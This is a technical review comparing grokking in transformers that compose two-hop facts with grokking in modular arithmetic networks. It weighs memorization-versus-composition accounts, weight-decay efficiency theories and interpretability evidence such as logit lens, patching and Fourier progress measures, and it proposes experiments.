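By the end of training, the logit lens also showed the second relation much more clearly at r2 in layer 5, and changing e1 or r1 no longer affected the reading there. For a query about Anna's boss's landlord, the network held "landlord" at r2 until the upper layers could combine it with Maria.

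Together, these measurements are strong evidence that the second hop forms during the delay. This also fits the efficiency theory, which requires the generalizing circuit to be slower to learn.

The measure's weakness is that it counts any change in the answer. An entity has only 20 of the 200 relations, so replacing "boss" at random will usually produce a query with no correct answer. A changed answer shows that the upper layers depend on the state, but not that they looked up the right fact about a different bridge. The patching experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues do test for this lookup, since they check for a specific answer.

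The evidence about the earlier stage is less direct. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network was "very likely mostly memorizing" at first, linking all three input tokens directly to the answer. But the tracing shows only that the answer didn't depend much on one layer-5 state. The position at r2 might, for example, have picked up the bridge from a lower layer, so replacing that state would have had little effect.

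However, a network that reliably composed facts through some other state should also have answered unseen queries, and this one couldn't yet. Memorization therefore best explains most of its early answers, even though nobody identified the weights that held them. Using evidence from networks that share weights across layers, He and colleagues dispute that the network changes its method at all.

Causal tracing also can't show why the change happened, because the causal strength would grow in the same way whether weight decay favored the more efficient circuit or the second hop was slow to learn.

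### Stronger weight decay, faster generalization

If weight decay drives the change, stronger weight decay should speed it up. Wang and colleagues tested this on the standard graph with a ratio of 9.0. Test-II accuracy rose sooner when they increased weight decay and later when they reduced it. They plot the accuracy curves but don't fit a formula to the delay.

The efficiency theory predicts this result, but so do several other theories. For example, weight decay shrinks the weights behind the memorized answers, which makes the network less confident and raises its training loss. The larger loss produces larger gradients, which strengthen any circuit that gives the right answers. A generalizing circuit could therefore grow faster under stronger weight decay even if it needed weights with as large a norm as the memorizing circuit.

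Researchers have found the same relationship in modular arithmetic and explained it in other ways, such as by the time large starting weights take to shrink. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that the time to generalize also scales with weight decay when one transformer learns two or three arithmetic tasks at once. Its explanation is that weight decay controls how many dimensions the solution occupies in the space of possible weights.

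A run without weight decay wouldn't settle the matter either, because Wang and colleagues think the optimizer's implicit bias also favors efficient circuits.

Zhang and Chen switched off weight decay late in training, but for a different purpose. Their network first learned to answer OOD questions and then got worse at them, and they wanted to know whether weight decay caused the decline. They continued four runs from two-thirds of the way through training, with and without weight decay.

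| Run | Final OOD accuracy with weight decay | Final OOD accuracy without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 93% |
| 2 | 63% | 78% |
| 3 | 82% | 87% |
| 4 | 70% | 42% |

Three runs ended higher without weight decay and one ended much lower. This gives little support to the idea that weight decay consistently protects or consistently erodes a general method. But four runs of an unusual network can't rule out either effect in the standard setting.

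A more informative experiment would vary weight decay and the ratio together. If the efficiency theory is right and networks memorize permanently below some ratio, that threshold should stay the same when weight decay changes, provided every run lasts long enough.

### What would a direct test look like?

The theory concerns the parameter norm that a circuit needs to produce a given logit, and the number of stored items may be a poor guide to that norm. The upper layers have to read Maria from an internal state, which may be less distinct than an input token. Suppose a copied fact in the upper layers therefore needs five times as much squared norm as a memorized answer. The two circuits would then need equal norm at a ratio of about 5, and at 3.6 the memorizing circuit would need less.

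We made up that factor of five because we know of no study that has measured norm per logit in fact composition. We also know of none that has tested for ungrokking in this task or removed the memorizing circuit to see how the network performs without it. Varma and colleagues did measure norms and test for ungrokking, but on modular addition and other small tasks with fixed rules.

To measure the norms, researchers could train one set of networks on two-hop queries with shuffled answers, which a network can only memorize. Shuffling answers only among queries with the same second relation would preserve each relation's usual set of answers. They would then compare the norms of these networks, at equal logits, with those of networks that have mastered Test-II. The theory predicts that the memorizing networks will need a larger norm as the ratio rises, while the generalizing networks will need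 about the same norm at ratios of 3.6 and 18.

Removing the memorizing circuit would be harder, since nobody knows what memorized answers look like in the weights. Researchers could instead try to block the attention paths those answers depend on. In the generalizing circuit, the position at r2 doesn't need anything from e1 or r1 until after layer 5. If training accuracy stayed high when researchers blocked attention from r2 to those positions in the lower layers, the network would no longer need any memorized answers that depend on those paths.

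An ungrokking test could measure how much weight norm a copied fact requires compared with a memorized answer. Researchers would continue training a network that answers Test-II queries correctly, using fewer and fewer two-hop queries. Every ID fact should remain the second hop of at least one query, because weight decay might otherwise erase copies that the network no longer uses. If copied facts and memorized answers require the same weight norm, Test-II accuracy should stay high even when the ratio of two-hop queries to ID facts is close to 1. If accuracy collapsed at a ratio of about 5, regardless of the strength of weight decay, a copied fact would probably require about five times as much weight norm as a memorized answer.

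## Does the network compute differently after the delay?

Wang et al. concluded that a network first recalls its training answers and later computes them through the bridge entity. He et al. argue instead that this two-step route appears early in training, and that during the long delay the network only connects more facts to it. But they studied networks that share weights across layers, and they measured a different delay from the one Wang et al. set out to explain.

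### Connecting facts to an existing route

He and colleagues used the standard graph but raised the inferred-to-atomic ratio to 18. They tested the network on queries that combine two OOD facts, such as (Carl, teacher, neighbour), and used the logit lens to check whether the bridge appeared in its middle layers. They describe three stages:

1. By about 100,000 steps, the network has fitted its training data.
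2. Over the next 200,000 steps, it begins to recover the correct bridge on these Test-OO queries.
3. After 1 million steps, its answers to them become stable.

In a second run, the researchers added training queries that each contained one OOD fact. The OOD fact was the first hop in some queries, as in (Carl, teacher, doctor), and the second hop in others, as in (Anna, boss, neighbour). They never trained the network on the test queries. Within 300,000 steps, the network recovered the bridge on every Test-OO query it answered correctly. When the researchers later taught both networks new facts, the two did equally well.

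He and colleagues infer that both networks use the same method. In their view, ID facts establish the two-step route early, and the delay is the time the network needs to bring in facts that receive less supervision. They repeat this conclusion in the abstract of the published version, from July 2026.

The first network was recovering the bridge by about 300,000 steps, but it took several hundred thousand more to turn that bridge into a stable answer. The second network had no such wait, so most of the delay probably came from the second hop.

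### Which delay did they measure?

The added queries effectively turn OOD facts into ID facts. Once training includes (Carl, teacher, doctor) and (Anna, boss, neighbour), the query (Carl, teacher, neighbour) is only a new pairing of facts the network has already used in the right positions. At a ratio of 18, even Wang and colleagues' standard network learned most such pairings before it finished fitting its training data. The second network's speed is therefore expected, and it is weak evidence about what happened inside the first.

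The high ratio also removes most of the delay that Wang and colleagues wanted to explain, the period when a network answers its training queries correctly but still fails on new pairings of the same facts.

The long delay in their first run occurs on Test-OO queries, which never appear in training. The network therefore has no memorized answer to (Carl, teacher, neighbour) for a generalizing circuit to displace. He and colleagues' explanation fits this delay better than displacement does, but that doesn't show how the network's method for answering training queries changes.

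Researchers would have to follow the same training queries through a single run to answer that question. He et al. instead compare networks trained on different data. Two networks can end up using the same method even if one of them started with a different one.

The architecture also matters, and He and colleagues limit their claims to networks with shared weights. Such a network can use the same stored copy of the fact about Maria's neighbour for both hops. A standard network needs a second copy in its upper layers, so a route that works for ID facts needs more changes to work for OOD facts than it would with shared weights.

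### A check at the standard ratio

Kohli and colleagues come closer to testing the claim. They also used shared weights, but at a ratio of 7.2, where Test-II accuracy does rise late. They examined saved copies of a network that passes its input through four layers twice. In the first stage, the network answered training queries correctly, although they could not reliably find the bridge with the logit lens. In the second stage, the bridge became readable, and the correct answers to Test-II queries appeared deeper in the network. Kohli and colleagues see this as a change from memorization to composition, which contradicts He and colleagues' view that the network keeps the same method.

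The different ratios may explain the disagreement. With 18 two-hop queries for every ID fact, a memorizing stage could end too quickly to be noticeable.

Both groups rely on the logit lens, which can find a bridge that the network doesn't use. This is a serious problem for He and colleagues' criterion. If a network has memorized the answer to (Anna, boss, landlord), it answers correctly, and training on the atomic facts makes "Maria" readable at "boss". The criterion would then count this query as using the generalizing circuit, even if no later layer used "Maria".

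Kohli and colleagues' evidence has the opposite weakness, since a network may use a bridge that the logit lens can't decode, but their interpretation is plausible. Training on atomic facts makes the last layer produce "Maria" at "boss" regardless, so if that answer is hard to decode at earlier depths, the network may be computing it too late for the second hop.

They also patched their networks by corrupting the first hop of a query, restoring the original state at r1 and measuring how much the correct answer recovered. In the network with shared weights, restoring the state at any layer of the first pass affected the answer. In their standard network, the bridge became readable around layer 5 on ID queries, but only from layer 7 on OOD queries. These results support the idea that some bridges come too late, but they compare architectures and types of query, so we can't tell from them whether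 the first-stage network was already using the bridge.

### Comparing two people

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows more clearly how a computation forms during the delay. They trained a standard network on attributes, such as people's ages, and on comparisons between people. To answer whether Anna is older than Ben, the network has to find both ages and then compare them.

During the delay, the layer-5 states for the two people gradually came to encode their attribute values, and the first person's state gained influence over the answer. Fact composition differed in that the bridge was readable from the start and only its influence grew.

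The order of the input may explain this difference. An atomic query about Anna's age gives her name before the attribute, while a comparison query gives the attribute first. The two queries therefore don't share a hidden state, and learning Anna's age as a single fact doesn't automatically make it readable in a comparison. Here the readable values had to come from training on comparisons, so their late appearance is better evidence that the network's method changed.

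### Right answers without a readable bridge

In a third run, He and colleagues added only the queries with an OOD second hop. The training data included (Anna, boss, neighbour) but no two-hop query that began with Carl's teacher. Accuracy on Test-OO queries again rose long after the network had fitted its training data, but the researchers didn't find the bridge in the middle layers when they used the logit lens. They call this "fake" grokking, because the accuracy curve looks like grokking but the expected circuit is missing.

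That name implies more than the logit lens can show. In a random graph, the only training example about Carl's teacher is the atomic fact that his teacher is Maria, so a network that reliably names the neighbour of Carl's teacher must be using what it learned from that fact. It may represent Maria in a form that the logit lens can't detect, as Ye and colleagues' network apparently did when they removed the ID atomic facts.

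Cross-query patching could settle this. If patching the state at "teacher" into an unrelated query ending in "landlord" made the network answer "Emma", the network would be composing facts through an unreadable representation of Maria.

When He and colleagues taught this network new facts, it memorized them but didn't learn to combine them with old ones. This is better evidence of a real difference. We don't know how often training produces such networks, because each run can take over a million steps and the researchers could try only a few ways of adding queries.

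### What happens when the network learns a new fact?

He and colleagues fine-tuned their trained networks on 2,000 new atomic facts, each of which gave an entity a relation it had not had before. To limit forgetting, they also included 8,000 of the old ID facts and the two-hop queries built from them. They included no two-hop queries that used the new facts.

Suppose two of the new facts are that Dora's tutor is Maria and that Maria's lawyer is Ida. The results depended on which hop used the new fact:

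| Query | New fact | Bridge recovered? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Dora, tutor, doctor) | First hop | Often | Correct almost immediately |
| (Anna, boss, lawyer) | Second hop | Yes | Wrong |

These results are for networks that had developed the generalizing circuit. To use new facts as second hops, they needed either another long delay or much more training data that included the new facts in two-hop queries.

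These networks succeeded with new first hops, which suggests that they had learned a general way to make such facts usable. Dora's tutor did not have to join Maria's cluster through another million steps of training. Nobody appears to have run this test on a standard network, so one might behave differently.

The failure with new second hops is more surprising. Because the layers share weights, the second hop has access to the fact about Maria's lawyer. But the network learned that fact from the input token "Maria", while the second hop starts from an internal state representing Maria. If the long training had made these two representations fully interchangeable, the network could have named her lawyer as soon as it learned the fact.

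This supports He and colleagues' idea that the route gradually comes to use more facts, at least as second hops. The old OOD facts became usable only after long training, and the new ones had not yet been trained that long. Fine-tuning could also have contributed to the failure by storing the new facts in a form that works only for input tokens.

### Is a shortcut a third kind of circuit?

Lin and colleagues write that standard transformers tend to solve two-hop tasks by a shortcut, the direct link from the first entity to the answer (for example, from Anna to David). This link formed when they added identity examples.

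In their simplified network, a relation mostly just raises the scores of a whole set of possible answers, and the entity's own scores then have to pick out the right one. The researchers saw a similar pattern of scores in a GPT-2-style network, and its accuracy fell along with the simplified network's as they added first relations to the task. The two networks probably use similar methods, although similar scores and error rates can't prove it.

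This shortcut is neither a memorizing circuit, because training included no two-hop queries whose answers the network could store, nor the generalizing circuit, because it skips the bridge when answering. It can still answer unseen queries correctly, so high accuracy on them doesn't establish that a network uses the bridge. This supports He and colleagues' point that a network's accuracy doesn't always reflect its method.

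But a shortcut this simple could not explain near-perfect Test-II accuracy on the standard facts. Lin and colleagues' task has only one second relation, and in its easiest version each first entity has only one two-hop answer. In the standard graph, Anna is the start of 400 two-hop chains, which lead to about 360 different people. Only about 190 people are anyone's doctor. If the network could use only these two sets, it would have to choose among about 35 candidates:

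360 × (190 / 2,000) ≈ 35

An association that began with "Anna" alone would be right about 3% of the time. One that began with "Anna's boss" would do better but would still leave nearly three candidates on average. To answer almost every query correctly, the network has to look up the right relation for the right person.

The shortcut finding therefore doesn't conflict with a generalizing circuit in the standard experiment. The two tasks train different things, and patching a bridge into the standard networks produced the specific answer that a lookup through that bridge would give.

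Lin and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in pretrained language models, which they fine-tuned on single facts about the real world. They used prompts that left out the middle step, such as asking in which city a novel, rather than its author, was born. When a model could answer the full two-hop question after fine-tuning, it also became more likely to answer the incomplete prompt with the author's birthplace. The model may have learned a direct link between the novel and the city, or it may have guessed that the prompt meant the author.

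### Memorized answers that depend on the bridge

A network can both recall and compute the answer to the same question, though the debate so far treats these as alternatives. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on 6,400 two-hop questions and gave 5% of the questions wrong answers. The networks could fit those questions, about 320 in all, only by memorizing their answers.

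At first, the network gave the correct answers even to the questions with wrong labels, and it learned the wrong answers only later. After that, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from hidden states, could still recover the correct answer from layer 5 for more than 30% of these questions, compared with 5% by chance. The network was apparently still computing many of the right answers while giving the memorized ones.

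Du and colleagues also removed information about the bridge from individual layers. This made the network worse at producing the memorized wrong answers, especially when they removed it from layer 2. The effect was smaller than for unseen questions the network answered correctly, but it shows that memorized answers can depend partly on the bridge.

This makes Wang and colleagues' causal tracing harder to interpret. The bridge state's effect on the answer could grow because the network has learned a new second hop, or because a memorized answer increasingly relies on the bridge. Patching experiments that check for a specific answer are less open to this doubt.

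However, the network in Du and colleagues' experiment generalized first and memorized later, the reverse of the order in grokking. It also needed its memorized answers to fit the wrong labels, whereas in the standard dataset the generalizing circuit answers every training example correctly. The experiment shows that recall and computation can coexist, but a network trained on standard facts may not need both.

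### Replacement, coexistence or gradual integration?

There are three ways to describe the change in a standard network:

- **Replacement.** The network first answers training queries from memory. The generalizing circuit then takes over, and the memorized answers disappear.
- **Coexistence.** Both circuits contribute throughout, but the generalizing circuit's share grows.
- **Gradual integration.** The two-step route already works for some facts when training accuracy levels off, and other facts join it during the delay.

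Researchers could separate the first two by blocking the route through the bridge after the delay. If the memorized answers have disappeared, accuracy on Train-II and Test-II should fall to about the same level. If they remain, the network should still do better on Train-II than on Test-II.

Integration makes a different prediction, about which queries the network answers midway through the delay. Suppose half the ID facts have become usable as first hops and half as second hops. If the two halves are independent, Test-II accuracy will be about 25%. Nearly all the successes should come from queries in which both facts are usable. If the fact about who Anna's boss is can't yet be used as a first hop, queries that begin with it should fail whatever the second relation is. If a general route is instead growing stronger for all facts at once, successes should depend much less on which facts a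 query contains.

The usual 3,000 Test-II queries are too few for this test, because most ID facts don't appear as the first hop in any of them. But the standard graph has about 448,000 ID–ID queries outside the training set. On average, each fact appears in each position in nearly 12 of them, which is enough to look for such a pattern.

| Hypothesis | Queries answered midway through the delay | Accuracy after blocking the bridge route at the end |
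|---|---|---|
| Replacement | No particular pattern required | Train-II and Test-II about equally low |
| Coexistence | No particular pattern required | Train-II higher than Test-II |
| Gradual integration | Successes grouped by fact | Depends on whether memorized answers remain |

Integration is compatible with either of the other two. Before the network can use Maria's landlord as a second hop, it may answer (Anna, boss, landlord) from memory. Once the route can use that fact, the network can compute the same answer. For this query, a computed answer has then replaced a memorized one, even though the route already existed.

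Some existing results support this combination. Wang and colleagues' network could already answer a few Test-II queries when its training accuracy levelled off, so the route probably worked for some facts by then. Ye and colleagues' experiment with withheld second hops also suggests that second hops, at least, become usable one fact at a time.

The best-supported part of the displacement account is that a standard network comes to rely on the bridge for training queries it could already answer. Experiments by He and colleagues don't test that change, but they do weaken the idea that a new circuit forms during every long delay. The claim that memorized answers disappear has the least support, because nobody appears to have blocked the bridge route in a fully trained network and compared Train-II with Test-II.

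## How does this compare with grokking in modular arithmetic?

For modular addition, researchers can separate the general method from the memorized answers inside one network and measure each throughout training. Nobody has yet done this for facts, so addition is a useful standard for judging what we know about fact composition, although the two tasks require a network to store very different things.

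### The discovery of grokking

Power and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the tables of two-input operations. Each number was a separate token with no built-in meaning, so the table's entries were a network's only evidence that 5 follows 4. They trained each network on a random share of the entries and tested it on the rest.

In their best-known run, the model trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. The model showed little sign of generalization until about 100,000 steps, and test accuracy took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

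This wait was much longer with less training data. In a task on permutations of five objects, with about 25% to 30% of the table in training, each percentage point removed made the median wait 40% to 50% longer. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make it five to eight times as long. Weight decay helped more than any other change the researchers tried on this task. With it, the model needed less than half as many examples as with most of the others. But the division run used no weight decay, because the researchers wanted to show how late generalization can begin.

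### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

Its method resembles turning the hand of a clock with 113 marks. To add 100 and 50, we turn the hand by 100 marks and then by another 50. It passes the top once and stops at 37, the right answer. The network does this with sines and cosines:

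1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, and the network's vector for a contains the sine and cosine of that angle.
2. It combines the two angles by multiplying sines and cosines, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1, the highest possible value, when c is the correct sum.
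4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies.

A single frequency would be enough to rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin. The network in the main run used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the table compares the right answer with the wrong answer 45, assuming that all five frequencies have equal weight.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
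|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 45 (wrong) | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At the first frequency, 45 scores 0.998, almost as much as 37. Over all five, it falls far behind.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Sums of these cosines explain 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The rest of the output had therefore only been adding noise.

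### Two losses and three phases

Because they knew which frequencies the finished network used, the researchers could go back to earlier copies of it and test the general method separately. They defined two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits (plus a constant). It is low once the general method works by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are missing. It is low as long as the network can answer its training questions from memory.

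Training then divided into three phases. One epoch here is one update of the weights, since each update used all the training data.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

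The training and test curves were flat for 8,000 epochs in the middle of training while the network changed how it produced its training answers. Test loss dropped only after most of this change was over. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up study of other group operations, attributes the delay to interference. The memorized part of the network adds noise to its answers on unseen pairs, and the general method has to become strong enough to compete.

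Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases to weight decay, because the sum of the squared weights fell slowly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. Regularization can't be necessary in every setting, though, because Power and colleagues' division run grokked without it.

It is also unclear whether cleanup removes a separate store of answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes two-layer networks and also finds three stages, but describes weight decay as pruning unneeded frequencies from a noisy version of the same wave-like representation. On this account, the memorized and general parts are more like a single circuit with many unneeded frequencies than two competing circuits.

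Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a sharper division in another task, in which the answer depends on the product of the values at 3 hidden positions in a string of 40 values, each 1 or −1. Before the network generalized, its predictions depended on many of its 1,000 hidden neurons. Afterwards, 6 or 8 neurons were enough to reproduce all its predictions. The weights of those few neurons grew rapidly around the transition while most others shrank towards zero. Tracking only the total norm, which fell, would miss this growth. Generalization isn't always delayed on this task, though. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, networks reached over 95% test accuracy on it at the same time as they fitted the training data.

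### How similar is the delay for facts?

Ye and colleagues compare their second phase, when Test-II accuracy rises, to grokking, which it closely resembles. In both cases, the network fits its training data early and generalizes much later, and its internals change gradually in between. More data can remove the delay in both. Nanda and colleagues found that training and test loss fall together when the network is trained on enough of the addition table. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' network generalized while still fitting its training data when the ratio of inferred to atomic facts was 18.

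"Memorization" is also an imperfect name for the first phase in both. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on addition and found that, before it grokked, it could already answer a + b if b + a was in the training data. On division, where order matters, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero. The early success on addition is comparable to the 9.2% that Wang and colleagues measured on Test-II, although we don't know which regularity their network had learned.

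The timing is harder to compare because the training runs used very different amounts of weight decay per step, ηλ (the learning rate times the decay setting). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the grokking delay as the time to generalize divided by the time to fit the training data. This ratio is about 1,000 or more for division, about 50 for the fact network, and at least 7 for addition modulo 113.

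| | Division modulo 97 | Addition modulo 113 | Fact composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Power and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| Share of possible queries in training | 50% | 30% | 38% (ID–ID chains) |
| Steps to fit training data | Under 1,000 | 1,400 or fewer | 14,000 |
| Steps until test accuracy is nearly perfect | About 1,000,000 | About 10,000 | About 700,000 |
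| ηλ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Steps × ηλ | 0 | 10 | 7 |

The fact network needed 70 times as many steps as the addition network, but the two went through similar total amounts of weight decay. We would expect this if the time to generalize is inversely proportional to ηλ, as *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* predicts for a simpler class of networks.

The match could easily be a coincidence. At a ratio of 18, Wang and colleagues' network reached 96.7% on Test-II within 25,000 steps, for a total of only 0.25 on the same scale. The division network generalized with no weight decay. Weight decay may determine how quickly some networks generalize, but the training data can change the result by a factor of more than 20.

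Grokking delays differ even between tasks that should be almost the same for a network. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication modulo 97, leaving out zero, is addition modulo 96 with the numbers renamed. Yet in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the delay for multiplication modulo 97 was about 3.5 times as long as for addition modulo 97. Since delays can vary this much between such similar tasks, we can conclude little from the size of the gap between addition and facts alone.

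### One rule or thousands of facts

A network that has learned modular addition needs only an angle for each of the 113 numbers and one way of combining angles, however many pairs it is trained on. A network that composes random facts must store every fact that links one person to another, because nothing about Anna implies that her boss is Maria. It can reuse only the procedure of looking up one fact and then another.

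This difference turns a critical dataset size into a critical ratio. Suppose each memorized answer costs one unit of squared weight norm, and that costs simply add up. For addition, let the general method cost G units. Memorizing D training pairs costs D units, so the two circuits cost the same when

D = G,

which is a fixed number of examples.

With F ID facts and an inferred-to-atomic ratio of φ, the memorizing circuit stores φF two-hop answers where the generalizing circuit stores up to F second copies of facts. If it copies every ID fact, at a cost of c units each, the costs are equal when

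φF = cF, and therefore φ = c.

The critical ratio of training queries to facts, c, does not depend on the number of facts, F. The critical number of queries, cF, therefore grows with the graph. If c were 2, it would be 76,000 for the standard 38,000 ID facts and 152,000 for a graph twice as large. This ratio is one way to make precise the "critical data distribution" that Wang and colleagues propose. Nobody appears to have found its value, which would require training at ratios low enough that networks keep memorizing.

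Modular addition may be more similar to fact composition than it looks. A larger modulus means more numbers, each of which needs its own angle, so G should grow as well. The critical size for addition might then be better expressed in training pairs per number.

### A task between the two

Wang and colleagues' comparison task has features of both fact composition and addition. Their dataset contained 1,000 people with 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute had one of 20 random values. The network has to store every value, as in fact composition, and then apply one rule to two inputs that it can process in parallel, as in addition.

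In the trained network, the lower layers retrieved both people's ages in parallel and the upper layers compared them. The network therefore needed only one copy of each fact, and it compared people correctly even when their ages had appeared in training only as single facts. So the randomness of the facts alone doesn't explain why standard networks fail on OOD second hops.

The same storage argument predicts that adding people while keeping the ratio constant should favor the generalizing circuit on this task, unlike in fact composition. Here the generalizing circuit stores no second copies, only a comparison rule of some fixed size R. The two circuits therefore need equal storage when φF = R, which is a fixed number of comparisons rather than a fixed ratio. Wang and colleagues report results for different ratios on this task but not for different numbers of people, so the prediction is untested.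 Varying the number of people would be a good test of whether counting stored items explains anything beyond the results that inspired the argument.

### Has anyone found a cleanup phase for facts?

Nobody appears to have measured one directly. Researchers have tracked the growth of the bridge route, but not what happens to the memorized answers.

The existing curves suggest that learning to compose facts may proceed differently from learning modular addition. In the addition network, most of the general method formed while test loss stayed flat. In Wang and colleagues' network, the influence of the bridge state grew smoothly while Test-II accuracy was already climbing. This makes it less likely that the network went through a long hidden phase in which it could compose facts but memorized answers interfered.

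A plausible reason is that the key frequencies serve every pair of numbers, so a network that can add some pairs by rotation already has most of what it needs to add the others. Facts, by contrast, can become usable one at a time, which is close to how He and colleagues describe grokking in networks with shared weights. Each fact might have its own short period of formation and cleanup, and averaging over thousands of queries would hide the boundary between the two.

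Researchers could look for hidden ability with a test modeled on restricted loss. Midway through the delay, they could apply the attention block suggested earlier, which stops r2 from reading e1 and r1 in the lower layers, and measure the network's accuracy on Test-II. If the network did better with the block than without it, memorized answers had been interfering with composition, and removing them would count as cleanup. If it did the same or worse, there would be little evidence of interference.

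A similar measure to excluded loss would be harder to interpret here. Researchers could block the bridge and count how many training answers the network still gives, but Du and colleagues found that memorized wrong answers can also depend on the bridge. A drop in training accuracy might then mean that the network had stopped memorizing, or that its memorized answers relied on the bridge too. Memorization and the general method are easier to separate in modular addition because memorized answers spread over many frequencies, while the general method uses only five.

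The parameter norm would be a simpler first check, since it fell sharply during cleanup in modular arithmetic. Wang and colleagues don't report it for their fact networks, but anyone who saved copies of the networks during training could calculate it in minutes.

### What the progress signals require

The measures from modular addition give earlier warning than the clustering scores for facts, but researchers need to know much more before they can use them.

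| Signal | What researchers must know | Changes before test accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | The algorithm and the final frequencies | Yes, by thousands of epochs |
| Excluded loss | The algorithm and the final frequencies | Yes, by thousands of epochs |
| ID cohesion | Which facts lead to each bridge entity | Yes in the larger network and, in Ye and colleagues' main text, on three-hop queries (their appendix differs); not in the small two-hop network |
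| OOD alignment | Which facts lead to each bridge entity | No |

Different runs can learn different frequencies, so restricted and excluded loss are better for explaining a transition afterward than for predicting it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no threshold for predicting when the transition will happen. ID cohesion avoids this problem because the bridge entities are known before training starts.

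The Fourier measures also transfer poorly. *A Toy Model of Universality* calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task." *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes two simpler measures for operations whose exact algorithm is unknown. The first, how few frequencies dominate a layer, tracked progress well on addition. The second, how strongly the layer's weights lean towards sine or cosine, tracked it well on multiplication. So a researcher studying a new operation would not know which measure to track.

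The clustering measure should transfer to any task with a known intermediate result. But unlike a low restricted loss, tight clusters don't mean that the general method gives right answers, because a network can have them and still answer wrongly.

### Does arithmetic have anything like Test-OI?

In the usual modular arithmetic experiment, every number appears in training combined with other numbers, whereas the fact about Carl's teacher appears only by itself. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) notes that an arithmetic dataset is a complete, finite table, with no underlying distribution in the usual sense. Researchers divide the table at random, so with 113 numbers and 30% of the table used for training, each number occurs in about 34 training pairs in each position. This design remains standard. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026)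 still trains on a random half of the modulo 97 table, as Power and colleagues did.

A few studies use a pattern to choose which pairs to hold out. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) puts a + b and b + a on the same side of the split, so the network can't answer one by remembering the other. This makes the test fairer, but still closer to a stricter Test-II than to Test-OI.

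*Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) reports that, with a modulus of 53 and only one pair from each mirrored couple, test accuracy reached at most 85% when half the data were in training. Removing pairs whose numbers differed by 1, 2, 5 or 8 had no effect as long as the mirrored pairs remained. Without the mirrored pairs, the same removal prevented grokking until the researchers raised the training share to 80%, when test accuracy reached up to 98.4%. Gaps in the table therefore matter more when the network has fewer other ways to reach the same answer. But removing pairs also made the dataset smaller. In addition, none of these experiments involved teaching a step alone and then testing it inside a longer calculation.

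Sums of three numbers would allow such a test. The network would be trained on two-number sums, such as 57 + 20 = 77, and three-number sums, such as 57 + 20 + 9 = 86. For a small share of the two-number sums, the training data would contain no three-number sum that began with the same two numbers. Those two-number sums would serve as the OOD facts. In the example above, the bridge would be 77.

If the network used one rule for every pair, it should learn the held-out sums at the same time as the other unseen ones, and there would be no third phase. If it learned the held-out sums later, a delay like Test-OI's could occur even without random facts to store. Researchers could also calculate clustering scores and Fourier measures for the same network and see which changes first. However, the network might rotate by all three numbers at once and never represent 77, so researchers would first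 have to use patching to check for a bridge.

### Attempts at a common theory

No study appears to compare modular arithmetic and fact composition in matched experiments. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest attempt at a shared theory. It adds network size to Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory. Huang, Hu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113, with 11 random seeds for each setting.

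Wider networks needed less data to generalize. A network of width 64 reached nearly perfect test accuracy with about 3,000 training pairs, while one of width 32 required 4,000. Wider networks could also memorize more random answers. A network should therefore grok when its training set is small enough to memorize but large enough to make memorizing inefficient. A network of width 8 was too small to memorize 3,000 pairs. In some runs, it memorized part of the data and then improved on training and test pairs together. In this case, the parameter norm usually rises instead of falling.

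The standard fact network has far more capacity than its dataset requires, so this theory correctly predicts that it can memorize first and generalize later. It is less certain that the rest of the theory applies to fact networks. Wang and colleagues found that larger fact networks generalize in fewer steps, but they tested only ratios at which the smaller network also generalized. If network size affects fact learning as it affects addition, larger networks should have a lower critical ratio.

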